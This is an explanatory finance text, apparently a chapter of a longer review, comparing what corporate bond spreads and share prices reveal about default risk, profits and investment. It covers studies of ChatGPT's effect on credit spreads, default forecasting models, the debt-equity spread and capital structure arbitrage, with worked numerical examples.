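Gandhi and colleagues argue that ChatGPT gave exposed companies the option to replace some labour with software. Nobody knew what this would cost, how often it would succeed or how much it would save. The option raised these companies' expected value and widened the range of possible outcomes. As in Merton's model, the wider range helps shareholders and hurts lenders.

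Option prices fit this account. After the release, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with a rise of 2.1 percentage points in option-implied equity volatility, which averaged 29%. The size of this rise is also about right. For a company with 29% equity volatility and debts, due in 7.4 years, equal to 40% of its asset value, Merton's model implies that the credit spread widens by about 7 basis points when asset volatility rises enough to add 2.1 points to equity volatility.

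Gandhi and colleagues' calibration is weaker evidence, since they choose the amount of uncertainty that makes their model produce 8 basis points, but it does indicate the relative size of the effects. In the calibration, the extra volatility raises share values by 0.35%, about a fifth of the 1.7% gain after ChatGPT's release, and higher expected profits account for the rest. Their model assumes that the higher profits don't benefit lenders. In Merton's model they would, but only slightly. For the company in the last paragraph, a 1.7% rise in the shares would narrow the spread by less than 1 basis point.

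The evidence is less favourable to the theory's prediction that most of the extra uncertainty is about bad outcomes. If that were right, options that pay off after a large fall in the share price should have become especially expensive. Implied volatility on those options rose by 1.9 points, about the same as on ordinary options, so investors seem to have expected larger moves in both directions.

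Analysts' earnings forecasts for exposed companies also became more dispersed. For each standard deviation of exposure, dispersion rose by about 16% of its average. This could reflect disagreement about AI, but the measure divides the spread of forecasts by their average, so it also rises when expected earnings move closer to zero.

One result is hard to reconcile with the explanation that exposure widened spreads by making companies more volatile. Gandhi and colleagues report that the effect of exposure on spreads stays stable when they control for each company's equity volatility. They treat this as reassurance that a general rise in volatility did not produce their result. But if the explanation were right, controlling for a good measure of volatility should remove much of the effect. At Campbell and Taksler's lowest estimate, 6 basis points for each point of volatility, a rise of 2.1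 points would widen spreads by about 13 basis points, more than the whole effect.

The volatility control may be a poor measure, because it comes from past share returns, which may not yet reflect a risk that investors expect to appear years later. Adding the volatility implied by options to the spread equation would be a better test, but their tables don't include it. They also give no figures for the test they did run. Until someone publishes the test with implied volatility, the evidence shows that exposed companies had both higher volatility and wider spreads, but not how much the higher volatility caused the wider spreads.

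The share gains and the wider spreads may also have occurred largely at different companies. The spread effect was 15.1 basis points in the half of the sample closer to default and slightly negative in the safer half. Eisfeldt and colleagues found the largest share gains at exposed companies with valuable data, and their portfolios gave most weight to large companies. Suppose one exposed company's shares rise by 10% while its spread is unchanged, and another's shares fall by 4% while its spread widens by 12 basis points. On average, their shares rise by 3% and their spreads widen by 6 basis points, although neither company's shares and bonds moved in opposite directions. Counting the companies that had both rising shares and widening spreads would help to settle this.

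### Relative and aggregate effects

The first version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) covered major model releases in 2023 and 2024. It found that long-term yields on both government and corporate bonds fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, which seems at first to contradict the spread study.

The two studies measure different things. Gandhi and colleagues use month effects, which remove every movement that all companies share, so they can't tell whether AI raised or lowered corporate borrowing costs overall. If ChatGPT had narrowed the average company's spread by 20 basis points and the spread of a company one standard deviation more exposed by 14, they would still have estimated a relative widening of 6. Their estimate that the wider spreads imply $1.39 billion a year in extra interest is likewise relative to less exposed companies.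 These bonds also pay fixed coupons, so a company would pay the extra interest only as it refinanced.

An exposed company's yield can also fall while its spread widens. For example, if government yields fall by 10 basis points and the spread widens by 6, the company's yield falls by 4.

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Forecasters on the site Metaculus moved their median date for general artificial intelligence closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. When the date moved closer, government yields and the yields of investment-grade companies fell, but corporate spreads narrowed only slightly, by an amount that could be chance. Most of the fall in corporate yields therefore came from government yields, so it is weak evidence about whether lenders thought companies had become safer.

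Spreads widened significantly around the releases that pushed the date back. Investors may have seen slower AI progress as bad for corporate borrowers in general. Exposed companies could still do worse than others when progress is fast. The S&P 500 share index and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no more than they would around randomly chosen dates.

Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, call the fall in government yields a puzzle, because standard theory predicts that interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi consider three possible explanations: lower expected growth, a shift of wealth towards people who save more, and an improvement in the government's finances that makes its debt safer. The response of yields may also depend on the type of AI model. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields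 fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

The result for government yields also depends on the length of the window. It is statistically significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release, after a correction for testing many maturities, but not over 30. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, so many of the longer windows overlap.

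An average spread can conceal opposite movements in different industries. MSCI's *Agentic AI Widens Tech Spreads, but Hardware Holds Firm* reports that, among high-yield technology and communications companies, spreads narrowed between the end of 2025 and March 2026 for industries that supply AI and widened for those it might displace. This grouping depends on what companies sell, whereas the ChatGPT studies measure what their employees do. A software company could cut its costs with AI and still lose its customers to it, and then both its shares and its bonds would fall.

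## How well the two prices forecast defaults, investment and profits

A price's reaction to news shows what investors came to believe about a company, but not whether they were right. To find that out, researchers compare prices with companies' later defaults, profits and investment.

### Implied and actual default rates

The longest comparison, *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, covers the American bond market from 1866 to 2008. Spreads averaged roughly 160 basis points, about twice default losses, which left investors a premium of about 80 basis points. Defaults come in clusters that a shorter sample can miss. In the railroad crisis of 1873 to 1875, companies defaulted on 36% of the face value of all corporate bonds, much worse than anything in the Great Depression.

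The gap between the default probability implied by bond prices and the historical one depends heavily on credit quality. Hull and colleagues found that the implied probability was almost ten times the historical one for A-rated bonds, about five times for BBB bonds, about twice for BB bonds and only a little higher for B bonds.

A forecaster can remove the risk premium from an implied probability by reversing the formula used earlier to test Merton's model. If q is the risk-neutral probability of default within T years, and θ is the Sharpe ratio of the company's assets, then

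real-world default probability = N(N⁻¹(q) − θ√T).

Take the earlier CDS at 200 basis points, which implied a five-year default probability of about 15.4% at a 40% recovery rate.

1. The point on the bell curve with 15.4% of outcomes below it is −1.02.
2. Chang, d'Avernas and Eisfeldt (2021), in *Bonds vs. Equities*, give the inputs that the rating agency Moody's uses: a Sharpe ratio of 0.546 for the market, and a correlation of √0.3 between the company's assets and the market. Multiplied together they give a θ of 0.30, and θ√T is 0.67.
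3. Subtracting 0.67 from −1.02 gives −1.69, and 4.5% of outcomes lie below that point.

The real-world probability is therefore about 4.5% over five years, or a little under 1% a year. With the lower Sharpe ratio of 0.22 from the earlier example, the five-year probability would be 6.5%.

The next table shows the reverse calculation, from actual to risk-neutral probabilities, using Moody's inputs and a 40% recovery rate. Spreads are in basis points.

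| Actual chance of default in five years | Risk-neutral chance | Ratio | Spread that covers expected losses | Spread including risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.7 | 1 | 9 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 4.9 | 12 | 59 |
| 5% | 16.4% | 3.3 | 61 | 208 |
| 20% | 43% | 2.2 | 256 | 599 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 713 | 1,192 |

The ratio is highest for the safest companies, but the premium in basis points is highest for the riskiest. A single price of risk for all companies can therefore produce much of the pattern across ratings, but probably not all of it. If an A-rated company has a 1% chance of default within seven years, which is close to the historical rate, the formula gives a risk-neutral probability of about 6%, while a ratio of ten would require 10%.

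### Tax, trading costs and realised returns

Tax may account for part of the remainder. American states tax the interest on corporate bonds but not on Treasury bonds. An investor who pays 5% state tax keeps 5.7% from a corporate bond yielding 6%, the same as from a Treasury bond yielding 5.7%. That investor would want a spread of 30 basis points even if the company could never default. Elton, Gruber and colleagues (2001), in *Explaining the Rate Spread on Corporate Bonds*, attributed 36% of the spread on ten-year A-rated industrial bonds to state tax, and only 18% to expected default losses. The tax estimate is open to dispute because it depends on which investors set the price. Pension funds, for example, hold many corporate bonds and don't pay the tax.

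Corporate bonds are also harder to sell than government bonds, and the eight-country study described earlier suggests that this explains part of their spreads. A CDS premium excludes the tax and some of the trading costs, so it is usually the better starting point for estimating a default probability.

Subtracting default losses from spreads may also overstate what bondholders earned. *How Credit Risk Is Factored in Corporate Bond Spreads* describes a Wharton study of American bonds from 1895 to 2022, which tried to explain why investors in recent decades earned little despite high spreads and moderate defaults. The extra return on investment-grade bonds was statistically significant over periods of a century or more, but not over the last 50 years.

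The two results are compatible because a small premium takes a long time to measure. Suppose the true premium is 0.8% a year and yearly returns vary around it with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. After n years the standard error of the average is 4/√n, so the premium reaches twice its standard error only after 100 years.

### Ranking companies and predicting the default rate

Spreads can overstate every company's chance of default and still rank the companies correctly. In the table above, each risk-neutral probability is higher than the actual one, but the companies are in the same order on both measures.

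Ranking companies by their bond spreads can misorder their chances of default when the companies also differ in other ways, such as how much lenders would recover. Suppose one company has a 1% yearly chance of default and its lenders would recover 20% of what they are owed, while another has a 1.5% chance and its lenders would recover 60%. Expected losses are 0.8% a year for the first and 0.6% for the second, so the first will probably have the wider spread even though the second is more likely to default. Differences in trading costs can have the same effect, especially among safe companies, whose expected losses are only a few basis points.

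Credit spreads have done badly at predicting whether defaults in general will rise. Over the 150-year record, share returns, share volatility and changes in GDP were strong predictors of the default rate, but credit spreads were not. Spreads also did not adjust after default rates changed. In the 2010 version of *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, the variables suggested by structural models forecast default rates better than the alternatives did.

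A changing risk premium could explain why spreads forecast so badly. If a company has a constant 5% chance of default within five years, and the Sharpe ratio that investors demand on its assets rises from 0.15 to 0.45, its spread widens from 118 to 341 basis points. Berndt, Douglas and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate Credit Risk Premia*, compared CDS premiums with Moody's default forecasts and found that the typical premium per unit of expected loss varied over time by more than a factor of ten. Using an average premium to convert a spread into a default probability may therefore greatly overstate the probability in a crisis and understate it in a boom.

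### Forecasts built from share prices and accounts

Lenders and researchers have other ways to forecast default. Many start from the *distance to default*, which measures how far a company's asset value is above its debts, in units of asset volatility. A simple version for the coming year, which ignores growth in asset value, is

distance to default = ln(V₀/X) ÷ σ,

where X is all of the company's short-term debt plus half of its long-term debt. Forecasters count only half of the long-term debt because most of it won't fall due within the year. If a business is worth 200 and X is 100, the distance is 3.5 at an asset volatility of 20% and 1.7 at 40%.

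On a bell curve, these distances correspond to default probabilities of 0.03% and 4.2%. The bell curve is unreliable for safe companies because sudden failures are more common than it implies. KMV developed a commercial version of the method in the late 1980s, and Moody's bought the company for $210 million in 2002, according to Bharath and Shumway's *Forecasting Default with the Merton Model* (2006). KMV replaced the bell curve with a record of how often companies at each distance had defaulted. The resulting measure, Moody's *expected default frequency*, uses share prices and accounts but no bond prices.

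Solving Merton's equations exactly adds little to such forecasts. Bharath and Shumway (2008), in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model*, tested American companies from 1980 to 2003. They compared the full model with a "naive" version that uses the same formula but roughly approximates asset value and volatility. The naive version predicted defaults slightly better. A broader statistical model that also used variables such as past share returns and profits predicted defaults better than the full model among companies it had not been fitted to. Bharath and Shumway conclude that the form of Merton's formula is useful, but that the probability it produces leaves out relevant information.

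Campbell, Hilscher and Szilagyi (2008), in *In Search of Distress Risk*, reached a similar view by a different route. They studied American companies from 1963 to 2003 and counted as failures bankruptcies, delistings for financial reasons and D ratings. Companies were more likely to fail if they had:

- high debts, low profits and little cash;
- a small equity value and a low share price;
- poor and volatile recent share returns;
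- a high equity value relative to the book value of their equity.

Adding distance to default to these variables improved the forecasts only a little. Accuracy fell quickly as the model forecast further ahead. On a scale where 0 means no better than using the average failure rate for every company and 1 means perfect, the model scored about 0.3 for failures in the next month and about 0.1 for failures a year ahead.

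The high ratio of market to book value in this list suggests that equity value alone is not a reliable sign of safety. A company that has lost most of its book equity may have a high ratio because its shares still have some option value.

*Value Investing in Credit Markets* (Correia, Richardson and Tuna, 2011) compared several bankruptcy forecasts. The sample covers 1980 to 2010, with 1,767 yearly observations of companies that went bankrupt and 194,981 of companies that did not. Each model ranked companies by their chance of bankruptcy in the next year, using only information available at the time. The models were scored by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a model ranked a randomly chosen company that went bankrupt as riskier than a randomly chosen one that survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

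| Forecast | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's expected default frequency | Share prices, debts and a large record of past defaults | 0.9325 |
| Combined statistical model | Accounting ratios, share returns, share volatility and size | 0.9262 |
| Simple distance to default | Share prices and debts | 0.9244 |
| Bharath and Shumway's model | Naive distance to default, profits, debts, size and share data | 0.9216 |

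The differences between these four could be due to chance. All four did significantly better than models that used only accounting ratios, and better than credit ratings. A model that used share returns, volatility and size without comparing asset value to debts also did worse than the four. Share prices therefore seem to help most when forecasters combine them with data on the company's debts.

Correia and her co-authors also ranked companies by the default probabilities that their spreads implied. These probabilities did significantly worse than Moody's forecasts, although the paper doesn't include a score for them. The conversion from spreads to probabilities used the same recovery rate and price of risk for every company, so the ranking was little different from one based on the spreads themselves. The probabilities may have done worse partly because the bonds had about five years to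 run, while the test was to predict bankruptcy within one year.

Because bankruptcy is rare, a forecaster with a score of 0.93 can still flag far more survivors than failures. Suppose 90 out of 10,000 companies will fail within a year, and that the scores of failing and surviving companies follow two bell curves of equal width. If the forecaster accepts false alarms on 10% of the survivors, it would flag about 72 of the 90 failures and 991 survivors, so only about 7% of the flagged companies would go bankrupt.

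The same study supports the distinction between how spreads rank companies and how large the spreads are. Correia and colleagues turned each default forecast into a predicted spread, assuming a 40% recovery rate and allowing for risk, and compared it with actual bond spreads from 1997 to 2009. Predictions based on Moody's forecasts explained 42% of the differences in bond spreads between companies, and 50% of the differences in CDS premiums. But these predictions averaged 197 basis points, while actual spreads averaged 342. Actual spreads were higher than predicted in 71% of cases with Moody's forecasts, and in 76% to 85% with the others. Since the predictions already allowed for risk, the other 145 basis points must come from trading costs, tax, a larger risk premium than assumed, or default forecasts that were too low.

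### Share prices as forecasts of profits

Default gives researchers a clear event to check. Share prices are harder to judge because they depend on profits over many years, and on the rate at which investors discount them. The simplest formula, for a company whose dividends grow steadily forever, is

share price = next year's dividend ÷ (discount rate − growth rate).

If a share pays a dividend of $1, the discount rate is 7% and expected growth is 3%, the price is $25. The price rises to $33.33 if investors expect growth of 4% instead, or if they accept a return of 6%. The higher price forecasts higher profits in the first case, but in the second investors expect the same profits and lower returns on their shares. A bond investor can remove much of this ambiguity by subtracting the government yield from the bond's yield, but no market price gives the right discount rate for a share.

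Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, tested whether forecasts of dividends could explain how much the American market moves. He calculated, for each year since 1871, what shares would have been worth to someone who knew all later dividends and discounted them at a constant rate. Call this P*, and the actual price P. If P is the best possible forecast of P*, the forecast error must be unrelated to P, since otherwise investors could have used P to improve the forecast. Then

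variance of P* = variance of P + variance of the forecast error.

If share prices are good forecasts, they should vary less than the value they forecast, just as good predictions of the temperature vary less than the temperature. Shiller found that they varied more, and were five to thirteen times too volatile for news about dividends to explain.

Marsh and Merton (1986), in *Dividend Variability and Variance Bounds Tests for the Rationality of Stock Market Prices*, objected that managers deliberately keep dividends smooth. If dividends follow prices slowly, P* can look smooth over a whole century even when every price was a sensible forecast. Campbell and Shiller (1988), in *The Dividend-Price Ratio and Expectations of Future Dividends and Discount Factors*, used ratios of prices to dividends, which are less exposed to this objection. They showed that, to a close approximation,

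log of price ÷ dividend = constant + sum of ρʲ × (dividend growth − return), over all future years j,

where ρ is slightly below 1. The relation follows from the definition of a return, as long as the ratio doesn't grow without limit. When prices are high relative to dividends, either dividends must later grow faster than usual or returns must be lower than usual. Campbell and Shiller found that expected dividends and the discount rates they could measure left much of the ratio's movement unexplained.

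Later research found that a high stock market predicted poor returns much more than high profits. Cochrane's *Discount Rates* (2011) concluded that essentially all the variation in the American market's price-dividend ratio corresponded to later returns, and almost none to later dividend growth.

That doesn't prove investors wanted lower returns when they paid high prices. De la O and Myers (2021) used surveys of analysts' and investors' expectations in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*. They found that expected growth in dividends and earnings accounted for most of the movement in price ratios, and expected returns for little. This suggests that high prices reflected forecasts of growth, and that shareholders earned low returns because the growth often didn't happen.

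A single company's share price is more informative about profits than a market index is. Vuolteenaho (2002), in *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?*, estimated that news about cash flows is the main cause of a single company's share returns. This news is largely specific to each company, so it cancels out in an index, while changes in discount rates do not because they affect many companies at once. If one company's shares double while the market is flat, the reason is therefore more likely to be better expected profits than a lower discount rate.

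Expectations of profits far in the future have a poor record, however. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok found that few companies sustained high earnings growth for many years, no more than would be expected by chance. Ratios of share price to earnings or book value were of limited use in identifying those companies in advance. A very high share price may correctly reflect a small chance of enormous growth, but the typical company with such a price won't necessarily grow quickly.

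### Spreads as forecasts of economic activity

Credit spreads have forecast the economy better than they have forecast the default rate. In *Credit Spreads and Business Cycle Fluctuations*, Gilchrist and Zakrajšek (2012) built an index from the spreads on individual American companies' bonds. Chang and colleagues note that this index had substantial power to predict consumption, inventories and output.

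Gilchrist and Zakrajšek then split the index in two. They estimated how much of each company's spread reflected expected default, using its distance to default and features of its bonds such as maturity and coupon. They called the remainder the *excess bond premium*. Most of the index's power to predict economic activity came from this premium.

So the part of the spread that makes it a misleading measure of default risk may also make it a useful warning of recession. One explanation is that the premium rises when banks and other investors become less able or willing to bear risk. Companies then find it harder to borrow, so they cut back. If so, wide spreads partly cause the slump that follows, and their success as forecasts doesn't mean bond investors predicted it.

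### Bond prices and investment

Economists have long tried to predict companies' spending on buildings and equipment with a ratio called Tobin's q, the market value of a company divided by the cost of replacing its assets. When q is above 1, new equipment should add more to the company's market value than it costs. But q calculated from share prices has been a weak predictor of this spending.

*The Bond Market's q* (Philippon, 2009) inferred the ratio from bond prices instead, using a model in which credit spreads depend on the value and volatility of the company's assets. In aggregate American data, this measure fitted investment about six times as well as the usual one. Share prices include the value of distant opportunities that may require little spending on equipment today, and may also include investors' mistakes about them. Both affect bond prices less because lenders' gains are capped.

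The UCLA Anderson Review describes another possible explanation, that bond investors are mostly professional institutions and know more than the private investors who trade shares. Chang and colleagues tested this explanation on investment by the 1,161 American companies described earlier. They began with credit spreads and equity volatility, which both usually rise in bad times. Each predicted lower investment when used alone. When they used both, the effect of spreads hardly changed, but that of equity volatility shrank by about 70%.

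They then replaced actual spreads with artificial ones calculated from Moody's expected default frequencies, which don't use bond prices. The results were almost the same. Bond investors' superior knowledge therefore can't explain this result, because anyone could have calculated a spread about as useful from share prices and accounts.

Equity volatility had a weak average effect on investment, but the direction of the effect differed between companies. Higher equity volatility was associated with more investment in the third of companies with the lowest spreads and with less investment in the third with the highest. Chang and her co-authors estimate that the effect turns from positive to negative at a spread of about 194 basis points.

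The signal is mixed because equity volatility can rise for two reasons. Either change in the table would raise the equity volatility of the earlier company, which owes 100 in five years, from 38% to 47%.

| | Asset value | Asset volatility | Equity value | Equity volatility | Credit spread, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 20% | 101.6 | 38% | 33 |
| Business loses value | 150 | 20% | 55.4 | 47% | 110 |
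| Business becomes riskier | 200 | 26.5% | 104.9 | 47% | 100 |

Debt overhang discourages shareholders from paying for new projects when the business loses value, but an increase in the business's risk raises the option value of their shares and encourages them to invest. In the data, equity volatility depends strongly on both asset volatility and debt, while credit spreads respond about three times as strongly to debt as to asset volatility.

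The pattern was much clearer with asset volatility in place of equity volatility. In all three groups, companies with higher asset volatility invested more than others with the same spread. The relationship was modest, with an increase of one standard deviation in asset volatility accompanying an increase of about 0.09 standard deviations in the investment rate. Asset volatility calculated from option prices gave similar results, so expected risk seems to matter as well as past risk.

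If debt overhang is part of the explanation, the effects should be stronger where lenders have more control, such as at companies close to breaching their loan covenants. The positive effect of equity volatility at low spreads was about twice as large at those companies as at others.

In the published version, *Bonds versus Equities* (2024), Chang and her co-authors call asset volatility an "unambiguously positive" signal for investment once credit spreads account for debt overhang. But when the 2021 draft used companies' debt ratios in place of their spreads, the effect of asset volatility was no longer distinguishable from zero.

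## Why the two markets disagree and whether the gaps close

Shares and bonds can look inconsistent because an investor has the wrong figure for asset volatility. The company in the earlier example owes 100 in five years, and the interest rate is zero. Its shares are worth 115 in total, and a CDS on its debt costs 450 basis points a year. A trader who thinks its asset volatility is 40% gets a premium of 325 basis points from Merton's model and concludes that either the CDS or the shares cost too much. A trader who thinks it is 45% gets 444 and sees almost no inconsistency.

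A stricter test is to look for prices that no set of beliefs could justify. Suppose a company's CDS implies a 20% chance of default within a year, assuming a 40% recovery rate, and its shares would be worth nothing in default. A one-year put option with a strike price of $5 would pay $5 in default, so it must cost at least $1. If it costs 60 cents, a trader can buy it, sell protection that pays $5 in default for $1 in advance, and keep 40 cents whether or not the company defaults, as long as the recovery rate is 40%. If lenders recovered only 20%, the trader would owe $6.67 on the protection and lose money.

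Few gaps pass such a test, and one set of beliefs can explain much of how the two markets behave. *The Risk and Return of Stocks and Bonds* (Dickerson, Ericsson and colleagues, 2025) builds a structural model in which shared risks drive the returns and volatility of companies' assets. The model reproduces the main movements over time in share and bond volatility, debt levels and credit spreads. *The Cross-Section of Credit Risk Premia and Equity Returns (Digest Summary)* (Gocek, 2015) describes evidence that companies with larger risk premiums in their CDS also have higher share returns, as expected if both markets price the same risk equally.

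In *How Integrated Are Credit and Equity Markets?*, Collin-Dufresne, Junge and Trolle compared options on an index of CDS premiums with options on the S&P 500. A single model captured many of the joint movements of the two sets of prices but could not reconcile their levels. Selling options on the credit index earned significantly more than selling options on the share index. The two markets seem to react to much the same news, but the price of insurance against it seems to differ between them.

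### What can push one price away from the other

Many investors hold only shares or only bonds. An insurer may have to sell a bond when its credit rating falls, whatever the insurer thinks of the company, and a fund that tracks a share index cannot buy it. The bond then stays cheap until an investor who can hold both shares and bonds notices the low price and has money to spare.

Short selling is the usual way to act on a belief that a price is too high, but it can be costly or impossible. Miller (1977), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion*, argued that without it the most optimistic investors set the price. Suppose investors' valuations of a share are spread evenly between $80 and $120, and the most optimistic fifth of them can buy all the shares. The price is then $112. If valuations spread out to between $40 and $160, the price rises to $136, although the average valuation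 is still $100. Optimism can raise bond prices much less, because even the most optimistic investor won't pay more for a corporate bond than for a safe bond with the same promised payments.

Hedging can move a price without anyone changing their view of the company. A bank that has reached its limit on loans to one borrower may buy CDS protection so it can lend more. If few investors want to sell that protection, the premium rises even though shareholders have learned nothing new about the business. In the share market, investors who own a company's convertible bonds, which they can exchange for shares, often sell the shares short to reduce their risk.

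Bonds also trade less often than shares, through dealers who may not watch the share market closely. *Speculation and Liquidity in Stock and Corporate Bond Markets* (Pasquariello and Sandulescu, 2022) models a trader who knows a company's true value and can trade both securities, while each dealer sees orders in only one. The trader prefers the security that is more sensitive to the news, which is the shares when default is unlikely and the bonds when it is likely. Dealers in that security protect themselves by moving their prices further after each order.

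Trades in more than 600 American companies between 2010 and 2019 fit this account. As the chance of default rose, each trade moved share prices less and bond prices more. Daily returns on a company's shares and bonds were also least correlated when default was either very unlikely or very likely. In both cases, news about the business barely moves the price of one of the two securities, so a weak correlation is not a sign of mispricing.

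### Private information and disagreement

Miller's argument explains why shares might be overpriced when opinions differ, but not why bonds might be underpriced. Banerjee, Breon-Drish and Smith (2025) try to explain both in *Asymmetric information, disagreement, and the valuation of debt and equity*, using a model where anyone can sell short and every investor can trade both securities.

1. A company with debt will produce an uncertain amount of cash.
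2. Each investor gets a private, imperfect signal about that amount. Investors dislike risk.
3. Liquidity traders, who have reasons for trading unrelated to the company's prospects, buy or sell equal amounts of both securities.
4. Investors can learn about other people's signals from prices. A number ρ measures how far they do so. At ρ = 1 they interpret prices correctly, and at ρ = 0 each thinks that nobody else knows anything useful and ignores them.
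5. The resulting price of the whole company reflects the average opinion plus the push from liquidity traders. The prices of shares and debt are their expected payoffs, calculated as if that price were the average amount of cash the company will produce.

The last step is to connect noise in prices with expected returns. Suppose a company owes 100, and its cash follows a bell curve with an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 30. There is no private information and no ordinary risk premium. Liquidity traders are equally likely to push the price of the whole company up to 140 or down to 100.

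| | Whole company | Shares | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price when liquidity traders buy | 140 | 41.3 | 98.7 |
| Price when liquidity traders sell | 100 | 12.0 | 88.0 |
| Average price | 120 | 26.6 | 93.4 |
| Expected payoff | 120 | 24.5 | 95.5 |

The company as a whole is fairly priced on average. But buying pressure raises the share price by more than selling pressure lowers it, while selling pressure lowers the price of the debt by more than buying pressure raises it. Shareholders therefore lose 2.1 on average and lenders gain 2.1. The same convexity makes shares more valuable when the business is riskier, but here only the price has become more volatile.

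Private information works against this effect. A typical investor's estimate of the company's value moves with the errors in that investor's own signal, while the market price averages those errors away. If the price is less volatile than the typical investor's estimate, expected returns are higher on shares and lower on debt. Disagreement strengthens this force, since investors who ignore prices rely more on their own signals. Banerjee and his co-authors show that noise wins at any level of disagreement if

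variance of liquidity trading > (investors' risk tolerance)² ÷ variance of the signals' errors.

Below that level the result depends on ρ. Strong disagreement then raises expected share returns and lowers expected debt returns.

The evidence the model is meant to match comes from analysts' earnings forecasts. Diether, Malloy and Scherbina (2002) found that companies with more widely dispersed forecasts later had lower share returns, while Güntay and Hackbarth (2010) found that their bonds had higher returns. In the model, beliefs become more dispersed either because prices are noisier, so investors learn less from them about each other's signals, or because investors are more inclined to dismiss what others know. Noisier prices match the evidence on both shares and bonds, while greater dismissiveness matches neither. Its prediction for shares is also the opposite of Miller's, whose investors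 could not sell short.

Analysts' forecasts alone can't separate liquidity trading from disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues propose estimating liquidity trading from how concentrated a company's ownership is and how often its owners need cash at the same time, then treating the rest of the dispersion as disagreement. If they are right, liquidity trading should lower later share returns and raise later bond returns, and disagreement should do the opposite.

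Evidence on risky companies partly supports the model. For companies with less than a 50% chance of default, the model predicts that a higher chance of default goes with lower share returns and higher bond returns, after allowing for exposure to market-wide risks. Low returns on distressed companies' shares are well documented. But *The Distress Anomaly is Deeper than You Think* (Avramov, Chordia and colleagues, 2022), which studied both markets, found abnormally low returns on bonds with high credit risk as well.

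### The debt-equity spread

Chen, Chen and Li measure the gap between the markets directly in *The Debt‐Equity Spread* (2026), published in the *Journal of Finance*:

debt-equity spread = actual credit spread − credit spread implied by the share price.

The company at the start of this section has a debt-equity spread of 125 basis points if its bonds have the same 450-point spread as its CDS and its shares imply a spread of 325. A high figure means the bonds are cheap relative to the shares. Chen and his co-authors found that companies with high debt-equity spreads later had higher bond returns and lower share returns than other companies, as expected if the gap tends to close.

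A mistaken volatility could produce a similar pattern without any mispricing. Suppose investors expect a company's assets to earn 5% a year more than the risk-free rate. For the company worth 200, raising asset volatility from 20% to 60% without changing that premium has these effects in Merton's model:

| Asset volatility | Extra return expected on shares | Extra return expected on debt |
|---|---|---|
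| 20% | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 6.7% | 1.7% |

When a company's business is more volatile, its debt bears more of the business's risk and its shares magnify that risk less. A researcher who underestimated the volatility would calculate a high debt-equity spread and then see high bond returns and low share returns, even if both securities were fairly priced. Chen and his colleagues report that exposure to various risk factors cannot explain their results. This is evidence against the explanation if their tests capture changes in exposure well.

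Errors in price data can also create false profits. If a bond worth 90 is recorded at 89, it looks cheap, and it seems to gain 1.1% when the next correct price appears. Dickerson, Robotti and Rossetti, in *Corporate bond factor replication crisis*, corrected for such errors and found that one well-known bond strategy, which bets that last month's price moves will reverse, lost over 90% of its apparent profit. Strategies that used credit spreads to measure a bond's value kept roughly half their extra return, which remained statistically significant.

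How companies behave provides evidence that does not depend on later bond prices. Companies with high debt-equity spreads were more likely to issue shares and retire debt, and their insiders sold more of their own shares. Debt overhang should discourage companies from issuing shares to retire debt, so managers who do it anyway may think they can get an unusually good price for new shares, or they may just want less debt.

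Chen and his co-authors interpret the results using a model by Greenwood, Hanson and Liao (2018), in which most investors specialise in one market and only a few move money between the two. A company is also well placed to move money between them, because it can issue new shares instead of borrowing them, and no broker can force it to close the position after a bad month.

Ma (2019), in *Nonfinancial Firms as Cross-Market Arbitrageurs*, found that such exchanges make up a large part of American corporate finance. Companies that were increasing their debt made about 45% of net share repurchases each quarter, by value. Companies that were reducing their debt made about half of net share issuance, excluding initial public offerings. The exchanges became more common when funding was unusually cheap in one market relative to the other, especially among large companies with easy access to finance.

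Ma also checked whether the companies had chosen well, comparing later returns on their debt with what their share returns implied, using Schaefer and Strebulaev's hedge ratios:

| What the company did | Later return on its debt, relative to its shares |
|---|---|
| Issued debt and bought back shares | 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points a year lower |
| Issued shares and retired debt | 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year higher |

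The differences are small compared with the swings in most share prices, but a company that raises billions can save a useful amount. The original gap may have been larger, since the companies' own trades would have narrowed it.

Companies that borrow to buy back shares are not always betting on relative prices. Gyimah, Siganos and Veld, in *Why do financially unconstrained firms borrow to repurchase shares?*, found that companies with limited access to finance were more likely than others to borrow for buybacks, and that doing so tended to reduce their investment and increase their risk of distress. Companies with better access tended to borrow for buybacks only when debt was cheap.

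### Capital structure arbitrage

Hedge funds and banks bet on the same gaps through *capital structure arbitrage*. A trader buys whichever of a company's securities looks cheap, sells the one that looks expensive, and hopes that the two prices converge. With the CDS at 450 basis points and the shares implying 325, the trade has two parts:

1. Sell protection on $10 million of debt, which brings in $450,000 a year.
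2. Sell shares short as a hedge. In Merton's model at 40% volatility, a 1% fall in the shares should cost the seller of protection about $14,300, so the trader shorts $1.43 million of shares.

The next table gives the profit or loss, in thousands of dollars, soon after the trade begins. The calculations use an assumed 40% recovery rate and exclude trading costs.

| What happens | CDS | Shares | Total |
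|---|---|---|---|
| CDS premium falls to 325, shares unchanged | +550 | 0 | +550 |
| Shares fall 29%, premium unchanged | 0 | +410 | +410 |
| Shares fall 20%, premium rises to 530 | −320 | +290 | −30 |
| Shares rise 25%, premium rises to 700 | −950 | −360 | −1,310 |
| Company defaults, shares become worthless | −6,000 | +1,430 | −4,570 |

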